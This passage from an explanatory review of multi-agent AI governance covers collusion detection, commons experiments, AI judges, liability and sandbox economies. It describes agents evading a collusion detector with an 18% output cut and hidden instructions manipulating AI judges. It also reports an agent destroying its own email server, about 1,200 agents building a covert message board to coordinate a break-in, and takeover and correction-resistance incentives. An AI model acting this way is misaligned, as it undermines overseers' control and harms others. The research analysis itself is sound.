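All three models date from 2025 and are smaller or faster versions built for low cost. More capable agents might calculate the fines better and comply sooner, or they might find the 18% cut.

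### Public or secret rules

The governance graph is public by design. If the rules, evidence and log are open, an auditor can replay each decision, and an owner can check whether a fine followed from the published rules. Tomašev and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They would withhold information about the market's internal architecture, monitoring systems and details of oversight from all its agents to prevent them from gaming the system.

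The 18% cut illustrates their concern. An agent can plan it without the exact thresholds if it knows that the detector measures shares and ignores prices. The notices in the market experiment revealed about this much, listing synchronised changes, market division and concentration as monitored but omitting the thresholds. The experiment therefore tested partly public rules and can't show how agents would behave if they could read the whole file.

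A threat can deter only agents that know about it, so Garra tested whether a penalty could work unannounced. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices over 300 rounds. On an index from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, they averaged 0.57 when their instructions stressed profitability. A warning that a regulator was watching lowered the average to 0.24. A hidden penalty, which reduced each agent's profit according to its accumulated overcharges, lowered it to 0.08, and Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they had recognised the penalty. Each condition had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

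Garra's hidden penalty probably worked better than Cahyono's unexplained one because the agents could learn from it. It rose and fell with their prices, and they had hundreds of rounds to discover that lower prices earned more. Cahyono's agents had four episodes, and even with the penalty, complying left them no better off. Hidden penalties may therefore suit small, frequent decisions such as pricing. An agent deciding once whether to sell its user's medical records has no chance to learn from earlier penalties, so it needs to know the consequences beforehand.

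Garra also tried a remedy that needed no detector, adding a third seller that drew its prices at random from around the old competitive level. The two agents' prices fell below the competitive level for the new three-seller market. This had a larger effect than either the warning or the penalty, but a regulator can't always add a competitor.

A designer can often publish the penalty and keep only the timing of checks secret. In the market with one good, suppose an inspector has a 0.2 chance of examining each round, always recognises collusion in the rounds it examines, and imposes a penalty of 500. The expected penalty for colluding is 100 a round, equal to the gain. The agents can know the chance of inspection and the penalty and still have no reason to collude, as long as they can't tell which rounds the inspector will examine.

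Randomly timed checks don't help when the detector cannot recognise a violation. The chance of detection is then zero, so no sanction is large enough to deter it. Keeping the detection rules secret may delay the discovery of such a gap, but one owner could probe the market with many accounts, paying only a few fines, and pass what it learned to all its other agents. Publishing the rules could let outside researchers find the gap first, but it could also let the agents find it first.

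It seems best to publish the prohibited conduct, the sanctions and the evidence in each case, but to give exact thresholds and inspection times only to auditors. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar restriction for reports of vulnerabilities and incidents, which only vetted human overseers and designated monitoring systems could read. The published rule should also cover the harm itself. If it had banned prices held above the competitive level, as well as specialisation and concentration, the 18% cut would have broken the rule even though the detector could not pick it up.

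## Rules that agents make for themselves

In the pricing markets, a designer wrote the rules and software enforced them. But a distant designer may set the wrong limit on the use of a resource, or fail to notice when conditions change. The agents that use the resource might set better limits themselves.

Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they catch some fish, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills, so they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each tries to catch 12 tons a month, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each has then caught 32 tons in total, compared with the 120 tons each would have caught in a year at 10 tons a month.

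One agent can still gain by breaking the limit. If it catches 20 tons while the others catch 10 each, the stock only recovers to 80. To refill the lake, the group has to cut the next month's catch from 50 tons to 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the agent that broke the limit gains 6 tons and each of the other four loses 4.

### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles behind arrangements that lasted:

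1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are members themselves or answer to the members.
5. Sanctions start small and increase with the seriousness of the violation.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
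7. Outside authorities respect the members' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small groups run local affairs within wider layers of governance.

These principles involve three separate powers: following a rule, enforcing it on peers and amending it. Designers can give agents one of these without the others, and most experiments have tested only one or two.

### Limits that agents only discuss

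The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation for testing how language models share resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone had caught and then talk. The agents could agree on a limit, but the simulation's code didn't enforce it. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories, used the same arithmetic.

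GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for 12 months in 53% of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept it alive that long. Poor planning explains at least part of this failure. When models chose a catch without any group discussion, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and the models that did better on this test also kept the resource alive longer.

Piatti and colleagues then added a reminder that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit. This extended survival by four months on average. They present the reminder as a form of moral reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the result of a calculation that many got wrong, so it is unclear which part helped.

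Talking also reduced overuse, which was 22% higher when agents could not communicate. But it gave limited protection against an agent that did not share the group's aims. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the total catch fell by almost half. In one run the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less but had no way to force it to.

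### Enforcement by peers

Agents with the power to punish face a second social dilemma, because punishing uses the punisher's own resources but benefits the whole group. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would use their own resources this way. In each of 15 rounds, each of seven agents received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally. Before contributing, each agent joined either a group without sanctions or one whose members could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent this way either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

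Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group and one contributes nothing. It keeps its 20 tokens but gives up the 4.6 it would have got back from the pool, a gain of 15.4. If the other six each spend 1 token to punish it, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five punish it, it loses 15 and is still better off than if it had contributed.

The game carried out every sanction automatically, but the agents could not change the rates or write a rule about who deserved punishment. The table shows some of the results, counting agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer as free riders.

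| Model | Mean contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free riders | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |

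People in a comparable experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at sustaining cooperation. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini largely persisted across changes to the game's parameters and prompt. But the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. Its payoff still fell to less than the 40 tokens each agent would get if nobody contributed, probably in part because it relied more on punishment. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, including the one spent on it, whereas a reward moves 1 token between members. The highest setting had only one run, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that a population can enforce cooperation and still end up poorer.

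### Large groups without a common rule

In a group of five or seven, each agent can follow what every other agent does. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write either collective or selfish strategies, first in plain language and then in code. The code then played for 20 rounds. Agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, and they could not communicate, punish or agree on a rule.

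Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The population ended up with 91% of the possible welfare when groups of four shared a resource, but only 15% when groups of 64 did. In a public goods game, the figure fell from 65% to 4%.

The payoffs in the public goods game explain much of why larger groups did worse. The game doubles contributions and splits them equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of what it puts in if the group has four members, but only 3% if it has 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users then copy their successful strategies. The exact results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earnings, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

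### Laws that agents write in code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents all three powers. In this version of GovSim, each of five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After fishing and talking, the agents can propose laws as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move savings through a common treasury or remove a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters a one-sentence summary with the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

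Agents in simulations had made political decisions before. *Project Sid* (2024) reports that agents in the game Minecraft followed and changed collective rules. In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), agents held elections, but according to Rehm the results had no effect in code.

Rehm ran eight models five times each in three environments. When the lake had its usual capacity of 100, the group reached round 12 with no starvation in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 runs with them. This result is promising but uncertain, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank to 65, the agents succeeded in 2 of 40 runs without laws and 2 of 40 with them.

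In the harshest environment, the lake's capacity fell to 56, so it could sustain a catch of only 28 tons, enough for four agents. The group avoided starvation in none of the 40 runs without laws and in only one run with them. Agents often proposed removing members but voted against it. Across the three environments, laws whose preview named a victim made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of caps on catches.

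Two changes helped in this environment. Extended reasoning raised the number of successes to 11 of 40, all achieved by removing members. Starting with 100 tons in the treasury also led to 11 successes, and in ten of them all five agents survived. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, but they no longer had to choose a member to remove. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote led to only six successes.

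Reasoning therefore helped here, whereas o1-mini's reasoning often led it to free-ride. The difference may come from the games. In the public goods game, careful calculation shows that an agent can gain by contributing nothing. In Rehm's game, it also shows that five agents can't live on 28 tons. The agents in that game can also bind one another to a plan.

### Rules, training and wording

The laws mattered for some models. With a capacity of 100, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided starvation in none of its five runs without laws and in four with them. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run, with or without laws, so its cooperation must have come from its training or the basic instructions. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one. Five runs per model are too few to measure these differences precisely, but an average across models would hide them.

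The experiment also can't show that agents benefit from writing the laws themselves. Rehm compared agents that could make binding laws with agents that could make none, so the benefit may have come from enforcement alone. With the lake at full capacity, a designer could have ruled out overfishing by capping every catch at 10 tons from the start. A fairer test would add a group that lives under a good law written by someone else.

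Wording had some of the largest effects. Rehm asked models to vote on one fixed law that would remove them from the shrunken fishery. Without a note, they accepted removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time under the collective instruction and 8% under the selfish one. Gemini's strategies cooperated only 39% of the time under the collective instruction, so an instruction's effect also depended on the model. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each instruction so that the results would not depend on a single word.

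Rules that work only with a favourable prompt are of little use when agents' owners write their own prompts. In Piatti and colleagues' main tests and in all of Rehm's runs, every agent in a group also ran the same model. A community of different models with conflicting instructions would be a harder and more realistic test of self-government.

### Institutions for research agents

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a population of about 10,000 AI researchers that share a budget for computing power. This resource doesn't regrow, and no agent can simply take from it. A few hundred persistent agents, called principal investigators, compete for grants and direct the other agents' work. The process runs as follows:

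1. A human, called the mayor, issues a call for proposals with a topic and a budget.
2. Each principal investigator in the invited labs writes a proposal or explains why the work is not worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One assesses the method, another the value for money and the third whether the idea is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the budget, and unspent money returns to the pool.

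Other agents can apply for grants to replicate or refute earlier results, so peers check the work but cannot punish anyone. The software enforces the budget, but the agents cannot amend the institution.

The labs filed about 150 proposals in the first calls and received a few tens of grants. One lab reported that growing a language model from a smaller trained one achieved the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, and nobody outside the system has reviewed the papers. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with unorganised agents or a central planner on the same budget, so the result is little evidence of whether the institutions helped.

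The first rounds revealed two weaknesses. First, agents can write proposals with almost no effort, and one small call drew close to a hundred. The judges' attention is a shared resource that agents can exhaust, and an application fee or a cap on proposals per lab could protect it. Second, the rules kept the labs' identities separate, but all the labs ran on the same infrastructure. One agent looked through the list of jobs on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

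### Who may change which rules

The case for letting agents amend their rules is that a limit can stop working when conditions change. If five agents fish a lake with a capacity of 100 tons, a monthly cap of 10 tons each protects the stock. If the capacity falls to 56 tons, the same catch leaves 6 tons, which grow to 12, and the agents empty the lake the next month. The agents can respond faster than a distant designer and may know more about what has changed.

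Some agents may also have few rules to rely on other than those they make themselves. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a network of independently run agents, and found technical infrastructure but almost no active governance.

But agents that vote for their own benefit have no reason to protect outsiders. In GovSim's river scenario, factory owners can pollute half the river every month and still count as sustainable, because the remaining clean water then doubles. People downstream would probably object, but they have no vote. The two firms in the pricing example would also vote for a law that limits each of them to 30 units of output. A cartel can satisfy most of Ostrom's principles, which help a community preserve what its own members depend on.

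Voting also brings back the problem of false identities. An owner who controls three of five accounts can pass any law. Copies of a single model could have a similar effect, even if they belong to different owners, if they tend to vote alike.

Even honest voters can approve a law whose harm appears only later. Rehm compared two versions of a law that removed a member in a crisis, changing only the time at which the removal took effect. Only 8% of votes favoured immediate removal, where the preview named the victim, compared with 55% for deferred removal, where the preview showed no victim. Most voters understood the deferred version, as two thirds of those who saw only the summary mentioned the removal in their reasons. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered support for both versions but did not close the gap. A law that suspends safety checks whenever the treasury runs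 low could pass in the same way.

Agents should not be able to change some limits. In Rehm's game, a validator that the agents can't amend blocks laws that would create resources out of nothing, set a catch limit too low for an agent to survive, or remove the last agent. It still allows agents to expel one another, so a designer who wanted to protect membership would have to add a limit on expulsion. Asaria and colleagues suggest keeping the size of the computing budget under human control, because the rest of the institution is text that agents could learn to rewrite.

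Designers could also test each proposal against possible future conditions and make laws expire unless the agents renew them. In Rehm's replay, a plain statement of who would later lose membership cut support for the deferred removal from 55% to 33%, so better previews would help but would not be enough. Stating a higher rule also helps. In the votes on the fixed law, a note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning lowered support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 for a note that the removed agent would not survive.

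None of this controls rules that agents make outside the channels their operators intended. Asaria and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation turned a shared software cache into a message board. The agents developed mailboxes, recruiters and conventions for vetoing plans, and used them to coordinate a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. No validator checked those rules, because the agents made them on a channel that their operators never meant to provide.

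## Judges, liability and the power to enforce

The validator in Rehm's fishing game could enforce its limits because a program could check them. It could compute, for example, whether a law left an agent enough fish to survive. Many contracts between agents will contain terms that no simple program can check. Suppose a buyer's agent orders a report from a stranger's agent for 10. The report must give the latest revenue and profit of 40 companies and assess their prospects. A careful report costs the seller 8, and a skimped one costs 4.

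### From contract to appeal

The agents use a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that holds money and pays it out under conditions fixed in advance. The buyer deposits the price and the seller deposits a bond. The program can check that the money has arrived, that the report was on time and that it contains 40 pairs of figures, but not whether a figure comes from last year's accounts or whether the assessment makes sense. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect smart contracts for complex tasks to need AI judges. The judge receives the finished work and the terms of the contract and returns a pass or a fail, and the program then pays or withholds the money.

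Suppose the buyer claims that three revenue figures are a year out of date. The dispute could then go as follows:

1. The seller hands over the log of its work. In their design for an economy of agents with different owners, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, require sellers to publish a digital fingerprint of the log before anyone evaluates the result. If a seller rewrites the log later, it no longer matches.
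2. The judge compares the report with the contract, the log and the companies' filings. The judge in *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulated legal system, must return a verdict, its reasons, the law that applies and a calculation of any compensation.
3. The program carries out the verdict. If the seller wins, it receives the price and gets its bond back. If the buyer wins, it gets its 10 back, and the bond goes to the buyer or into an insurance pool.
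4. The loser can appeal, and the program holds the money until a second judge or a panel of people has decided.

AI judges seem well suited to some factual disputes. When bettors on the prediction market Polymarket dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token can settle it by vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced models with access to public information closely matched the final results. However, the voters can be wrong, and it is easier to judge whether an event happened than whether an analysis was careful. The models could not predict from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise, because disputes mostly came from late or conflicting information. Clearer contracts may therefore not prevent many disputes.

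### What a judge's mistakes cost

Suppose 10,000 sellers each deliver one report, and 1% of them break the contract. An AI judge reviews every report, catches 80% of the violations and wrongly condemns 2% of the innocent sellers. It condemns 80 of the 100 guilty sellers and 198 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Although it judges almost 98% of the reports correctly, 71% of the 278 sellers it condemns are innocent.

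Withholding payment is a sufficient penalty for skimping on a report. A seller who skimps gets paid only 20% of the time and loses 2 on average, while a careful seller still gains 1.8.

Sellers must post a bond when they could gain more by cheating. Suppose one of the 40 companies offers the seller 78 to make its prospects look better. A verdict against the seller must cost it at least 100, made up of the price of 10 and a bond of 90, because 0.8 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 78. Wrong verdicts now cost an honest seller an average of 2 per report, which is its entire profit. If the program takes all 278 bonds automatically, honest sellers lose 17,820 and guilty ones lose 7,200.

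Permanent exclusion does even more damage. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to rapidly and automatically block agents that breach trust, for example by revoking their credentials. If a single verdict against a seller excluded it permanently, about half of the honest sellers would be excluded after 35 reports each.

The table shows how appeals, or a narrower set of cases, would change the result.

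| Procedure | Guilty sellers condemned | Honest sellers condemned | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reviews all reports, no appeal | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Appeal to an independent judge | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Appeal to a copy that repeats every mistake | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Judge reviews only disputed reports, no appeal | 80 | 4 | 95% |

The independent judge has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes on different reports. More guilty sellers escape, so the bond has to rise to about 112, but wrong verdicts then cost an honest seller only 0.05 per report.

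The last row assumes that buyers dispute every violation and only 200 of the careful reports. They will do this only if they can recognise bad work and lose something by complaining without cause. If a winning buyer receives the bond of 90 and a refund of 10, disputing a careful report earns 2 on average, so buyers would dispute everything. A fee of slightly more than 2, returned to buyers who win, would prevent this.

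People could also confirm each forfeiture. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the 278 condemnations would take 46 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000 reports. Reviewing only the condemnations would still miss the 20 guilty sellers that the judge had cleared.

The judge can have options besides pass and fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. In *Agoran* (2025), a proposed marketplace for mobile networks, an AI arbiter gives a warning in borderline cases and reserves automatic fines for malicious or fabricated messages.

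### Biases and manipulation

These calculations assume the judge's mistakes are random, but a seller can learn what sways a judge and write its reports accordingly. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested 15 AI judges for such weaknesses. Each judge chose between a better and a worse answer, then chose again after a change that should not have mattered, such as a fake citation added to the worse answer. Seven judges were ordinary language models, and the other eight were typed decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The researchers called a judge biased in a test if the change clearly altered at least 5% of its verdicts, beyond those that changed when they repeated the question unaltered.

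All eight decision models were biased in at least three of the twelve tests. When the researchers put the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. All eight also changed some verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The language models from 2026 rarely changed their verdicts after a swap, but tone, cited authority and padding could still influence them.

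The decision models were 37 times cheaper than those language models. A dispute over a report worth 10 doesn't justify an expensive judge, so platforms have a reason to choose the decision models, even though they are easier to sway. An appeal to a better model would help less than the table implies, because the same prompts tended to mislead both types. But these judges compared pairs of answers, and their error rates could differ when they judge a single report.

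LLM judges may also favour work labelled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate selections of story elements on a scale from 1 to 7. A selection labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than one labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, the judges' preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness.

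*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of images and text also gave their own outputs higher scores. Such gaps can reflect real differences in quality. In Chae and colleagues' data, for example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections more than a point above the others, but nearly every other judge ranked them highly too. A platform can easily remedy the label effect by removing names and model labels from the file before the judge sees it.

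A preference for long answers is harder to correct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the strength of this preference varied between model families, so a correction tuned to one provider's judge may fail on another's. A platform that changes its judge would have to test the correction again.

Deliberate attacks are a greater danger, because the accused seller wrote the report that the judge has to read and can hide instructions in it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier research in which optimised attacks could make judges classify every harmful output as safe, and a vote among several judges gave only partial protection. Tomašev and colleagues want judges to come from independent bodies and to be strictly assessed. One test would be to submit reports of known quality. A judge with a 2% error rate would wrongly condemn about 10 of 500 careful reports. The test should also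 include reports written to deceive the judge.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the buyer relied on the outdated figures and lost 1,000 on an investment. A refund of 10 and a bond of 90 leave 900 unpaid. Several parties could have prevented the loss. The same is true of a case that *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) takes from the *Agents of Chaos* study, in which an agent destroyed its own email server to protect a secret. The agent's owner had given it unrestricted access to the machine, the developer had trained the model that approved the plan, and an outsider had manipulated the agent into drastic action.

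In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt analyzes AI agents through agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Agency law relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which Kolt argues may work poorly for AI agents that act at great speed and scale and decide in ways people can't interpret.

Liability should give each party a reason to take the precautions it can take most cheaply. Suppose 1% of reports contain an error that costs the buyer 1,000, so the expected loss is 10 per report.

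- The owner of the selling agent could check each report for 3 and lower the risk to 0.2%. This saves buyers 8 per report, but an owner who doesn't have to compensate them gains nothing by paying for it.
- The developer of the agent's model could halve the errors in all 10,000 reports for 20,000, saving buyers 50,000. An owner who sells 100 reports would save at most 500, so no single owner would pay for the improvement. The developer could recover the cost by charging all the owners more, but only if they could tell that the new model was better.
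- The platform sees every dispute and could exclude the worst sellers. It earns fees from them, though, so it has a reason to keep them unless it shares the losses.
- An insurer profits when its clients cause fewer losses. If it can verify the owner's check, it might charge 4 per report with the check and 12 without, and the owner would gain 5 by checking. If it can't verify the check, it has to charge everyone the same, and insured owners have no reason to pay for checks.

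Tomašev and colleagues also want insurers to set conditions for market entry and to vary premiums with an agent's role and tasks. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but if thousands of sellers run the same model, a single flaw could lead to claims from all of them in the same week.

Liability for a loss is harder to assign when many agents caused it, because each may have contributed a small part. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as one legal entity without tracing the fault to particular employees. That works for a team of agents with one owner, but when the agents belong to unrelated owners, there is no firm to sue unless the law creates one.

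### Letting AI systems own property

Tomašev and colleagues credit Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh with outlining how autonomous agents could form an economy coordinated by markets. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh ask what institutions such markets would need. One possibility is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and pay damages themselves.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue on safety grounds for letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts. They describe people and powerful AI systems with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to disempower the other first. An AI system with no legal rights has little to lose from conflict. With those rights, it can make many small trades with people, and either side would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked.

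The argument depends on trade being worth more to an AI system than an attack. Suppose trade brings the system 2 per round, and each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. Continued trade is then worth an expected total of 20. A takeover attempt that succeeds half the time, and otherwise brings nothing, is more attractive if success is worth over 40. More capable AI systems could have both a higher chance of success and more to gain from it.

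People might also have less to offer over time. An agent that is better than people at everything can still benefit from trading with them, because its time and computing power have other uses, but this doesn't guarantee people enough income to live on. Property rights could make conflict more dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a group of agents with enough resources might resist attempts to correct it, and they propose limiting how much power and computing resources agents can accumulate.

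If a system makes a thousand copies of itself, the law has to decide which of them own its property and owe its debts. Owners could also limit their liability by handing risky work to agents with few assets. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, would hold the people or organisations that operate agents accountable, because they can copy, replace or reconfigure the agents. Ruan and Zhang likewise trace every agent to a human owner, who bears its penalties.

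### Official measures

Official measures on agents include standards work, voluntary guidance and laws that don't yet fully apply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering interoperability, security and testing. According to Ruan, it asked for information on agent security by March and set an April deadline for a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

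The EU's AI Act requires risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment has delayed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for purely financial losses, so it would not cover the buyer's bad investment.

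### Separating the powers

A judge is of little use if an agent can approve its own work. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan argues that existing frameworks allow this when the same agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. Ruan proposes giving these powers to separate branches. One sets the rules, another does the work, and a third verifies the result before anyone receives it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the foundation behind the blockchain it recommends.

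*AgentCity* has agents write the rules for particular tasks, software carry them out, and people settle disputes. People also write the basic rules, including the minimum deposits and how the system calculates reputations. Agents can decide what work to do, but not how the system evaluates them.

Törnberg is more concerned with how judges keep their authority. The main example is a scientific journal run by AI agents, whose editors would keep their positions only as long as their past decisions proved sound. Independent appeals could overturn those decisions. Törnberg would also judge whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves. But judging editors by their record could make them conform and could concentrate power among existing editors. Törnberg runs such a journal, MoltJournal, and proposes testing rules on matched populations of agents.

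Separate branches offer less protection if they all run on the same model. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a compromised model provider could simultaneously affect many agents and the systems that check them.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, object to adding ever more algorithmic controllers. They want audits led by people, and records of each agent's objectives so that responsibility can be traced to a person. People can't review every transaction at machine speed, but the 46 hours of review in the example suggest they could review the condemnations.

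### Who can overrule the institution

In *AgentCity*, a panel of people can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the basic rules. Ruan and Zhang recommend seven members and require at least five. Members can't judge cases that involve their own agents, and none may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row.

Each of the seven members also deposits a stake, and the stakes add up to the value of the project the panel oversees. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing a large enough majority would cost 67% to 80% of that value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But an attacker who bribes five of the seven pays 71%, and keeps the other 29% if it can take the whole project. The stakes also deter bribery only if members fear losing them, and taking a stake requires a two-thirds vote of the panel, which the bribed members would control. The design includes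 a watchdog, but it would have to be independent of the panel to solve this.

Fees and forfeited stakes help pay for governance in *AgentCity*, which under its default settings takes in $51,000 a month and spends $98,700. An institution short of money has a reason to tolerate wrong convictions when those convictions bring in revenue. In the example with 10,000 reports, most of the forfeited money came from honest sellers. Paying judges a fixed fee that does not depend on their verdicts would be safer.

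*AgentCity* sets out an experiment with up to 1,000 agents, but its adjudicators are simulated and follow fixed rules, so it can't test whether human adjudicators would take bribes or make poor decisions. Ruan and Zhang admit that their design has no defence left if the adjudicators are compromised and most agents are hostile.

A platform operator that chooses the judge model and writes its instructions can favour its largest customers without bribing anyone, by making a small change that outsiders never see. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could capture the enforcement system and disable it or use it as a weapon. They recommend several independent overseers with authority to investigate and intervene. Buyers and sellers could also choose a judge from outside the platform when they sign the contract, before either knows who will need it.

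A court can overrule the platform only if somebody can carry out the court's order. Nobody can recover a wrongly forfeited bond from a smart contract that cannot be changed, but if a few people hold keys that can change the contract, they become targets for bribery. The keys would be safest with several named people who answer to different organisations and whom a court can order to act.

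## Sandboxed economies and their borders

A court order can take weeks, and AI agents can make thousands of decisions before anyone files a complaint. In the meantime, a platform can limit how far a crash or fraud spreads by separating its agents' market from the human economy. How well this works depends on the border between the two.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by origin and by border. A sandbox economy is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, and spontaneous if it grows up as people adopt agents. Its border is more or less permeable. Permeability is the extent to which events inside can affect the outside, and the reverse. Each combination has a possible example:

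| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Magentic Marketplace, where simulated customers ordered meals that nobody cooked | Project Deal, where agents sold employees' real belongings |
| Spontaneous | Agents that swap computing credits which no bank or shop accepts | Shopping assistants that buy from sellers' agents on the open web |

The swapped credits are hypothetical, but Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some separation could arise by itself if people and AI systems found it hard to do business with each other. In a spontaneous economy with a fully permeable border, agents take part in the human economy, so it is hardly a sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless policy changes.

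*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a deliberately open economy, with a global market that anyone can join without permission. Agents would hold their own wallets and have identities independent of any human operator. If such an agent caused a loss, a court might find no owner to hold responsible.

### Who decides how permeable the border is

Tomašev and colleagues call permeability "the critical and controllable design variable", but also argue that no single actor controls it. Both claims can be true. Suppose ten platforms host agent markets that trade with one another. A platform that opens its border to the human economy attracts business worth 5, but each open border adds a risk of contagion that costs every platform 1. Opening therefore brings a platform a net gain of 4, whatever the others do. If all ten open, each gains 5 and loses 10, leaving it 5 worse off than if all had stayed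 closed.

This is another social dilemma. A platform that stays closed while the other nine open gives up the extra business and still loses 9. The platforms can control permeability only together, through an agreement or a law.

A government can change the payoffs for every platform under its authority. Tomašev and colleagues mention, for example, making it illegal to transact with unregistered agents. They also expect the rules to differ between sectors, with agents perhaps having to pass tests in an impermeable sandbox before doing high-risk work. Platforms in other countries could still keep their borders open.

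### From the weather forecast to the radiator

Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised pilots on narrow tasks, such as running the energy grid of a university campus. In such a pilot, each building might have an agent that controls its heating and trades electricity with the other buildings' agents.

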